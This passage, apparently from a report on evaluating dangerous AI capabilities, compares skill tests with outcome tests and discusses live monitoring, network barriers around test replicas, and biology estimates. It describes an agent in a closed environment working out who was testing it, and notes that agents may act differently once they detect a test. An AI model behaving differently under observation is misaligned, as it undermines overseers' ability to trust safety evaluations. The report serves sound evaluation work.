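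Live monitoring also affects the results. If a monitor stops an agent that is about to contact a real person, the evaluator doesn't know whether the attempt would have worked. Counting it as a failure makes the agent look less capable, and discarding it has the problems described earlier for unintended solutions. In the invented example, if the monitor had stopped five of the 79 unsuccessful runs, the evaluator should report the outcome score as a range from 21% to 26%.

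Technical barriers are a better way to keep the agent inside the replica than instructions alone. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, warns against relying only on prompts or a model's own safeguards in its guidance *Securing AI testing environments*, published on 12 November 2026. It recommends limiting agents' permissions, using login details that expire quickly, and rehearsing emergency shutdowns. Barriers also make the measurement better, because a prompt that forbids deceiving people changes which routes the agent considers. With a barrier at the edge of the network, the agent is still free to deceive the simulated staff inside it.

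Closing the replica network can make the result less reliable even when it removes no route to the outcome, because the barrier can reveal to the agent that it is being tested, and the agent may then behave differently than it would on a network it believed was real. In an experiment that AISI published in April, an agent in a closed environment worked out which organisation was running it, who one of the operators probably was, and when some of the institute's research had taken place.

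Evaluators can't safely let volunteers complete a biological attack to see how many succeed, as they can with a cyberattack on a closed network. They have to combine trials on harmless organisms with estimates for the steps they can't test, so an outcome score for biology will always include more judgement than one measured on a closed network.

### Decisions that still call for a skill test

Skill tests are cheap and easy to repeat, so a developer can run them on every version of a model during training. They can also give earlier warning than an outcome test. Suppose an attack requires five independent steps. If an agent passes each step half the time, it completes the attack in 3% of runs, and an evaluator who does ten runs will probably see no success. If its chance at each step rises to 80%, it completes the attack in 33% of runs. The outcome score stays close to zero while the step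 scores first improve, then climbs quickly, so a developer who waited for it to rise could have very little time to prepare safeguards.

Skill tests are the right choice for deciding when to run a full outcome test, or for checking whether a new training method has made a model better at finding flaws. That check requires the agent to use the intended route, since a shortcut would hide the difference. Software makers also need to know how good models are at writing exploits, even if criminals have other routes, because that skill determines how fast the makers must release updates and get customers to install them.

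A low score on a skill test can also support a decision to release a model without further safeguards, if every route to the dangerous outcome requires that skill and the attacker can't get it elsewhere. If the evaluator can't show that both conditions hold, they can use a high score as a reason to run the outcome test sooner, but they shouldn't cancel the test because of a low one.
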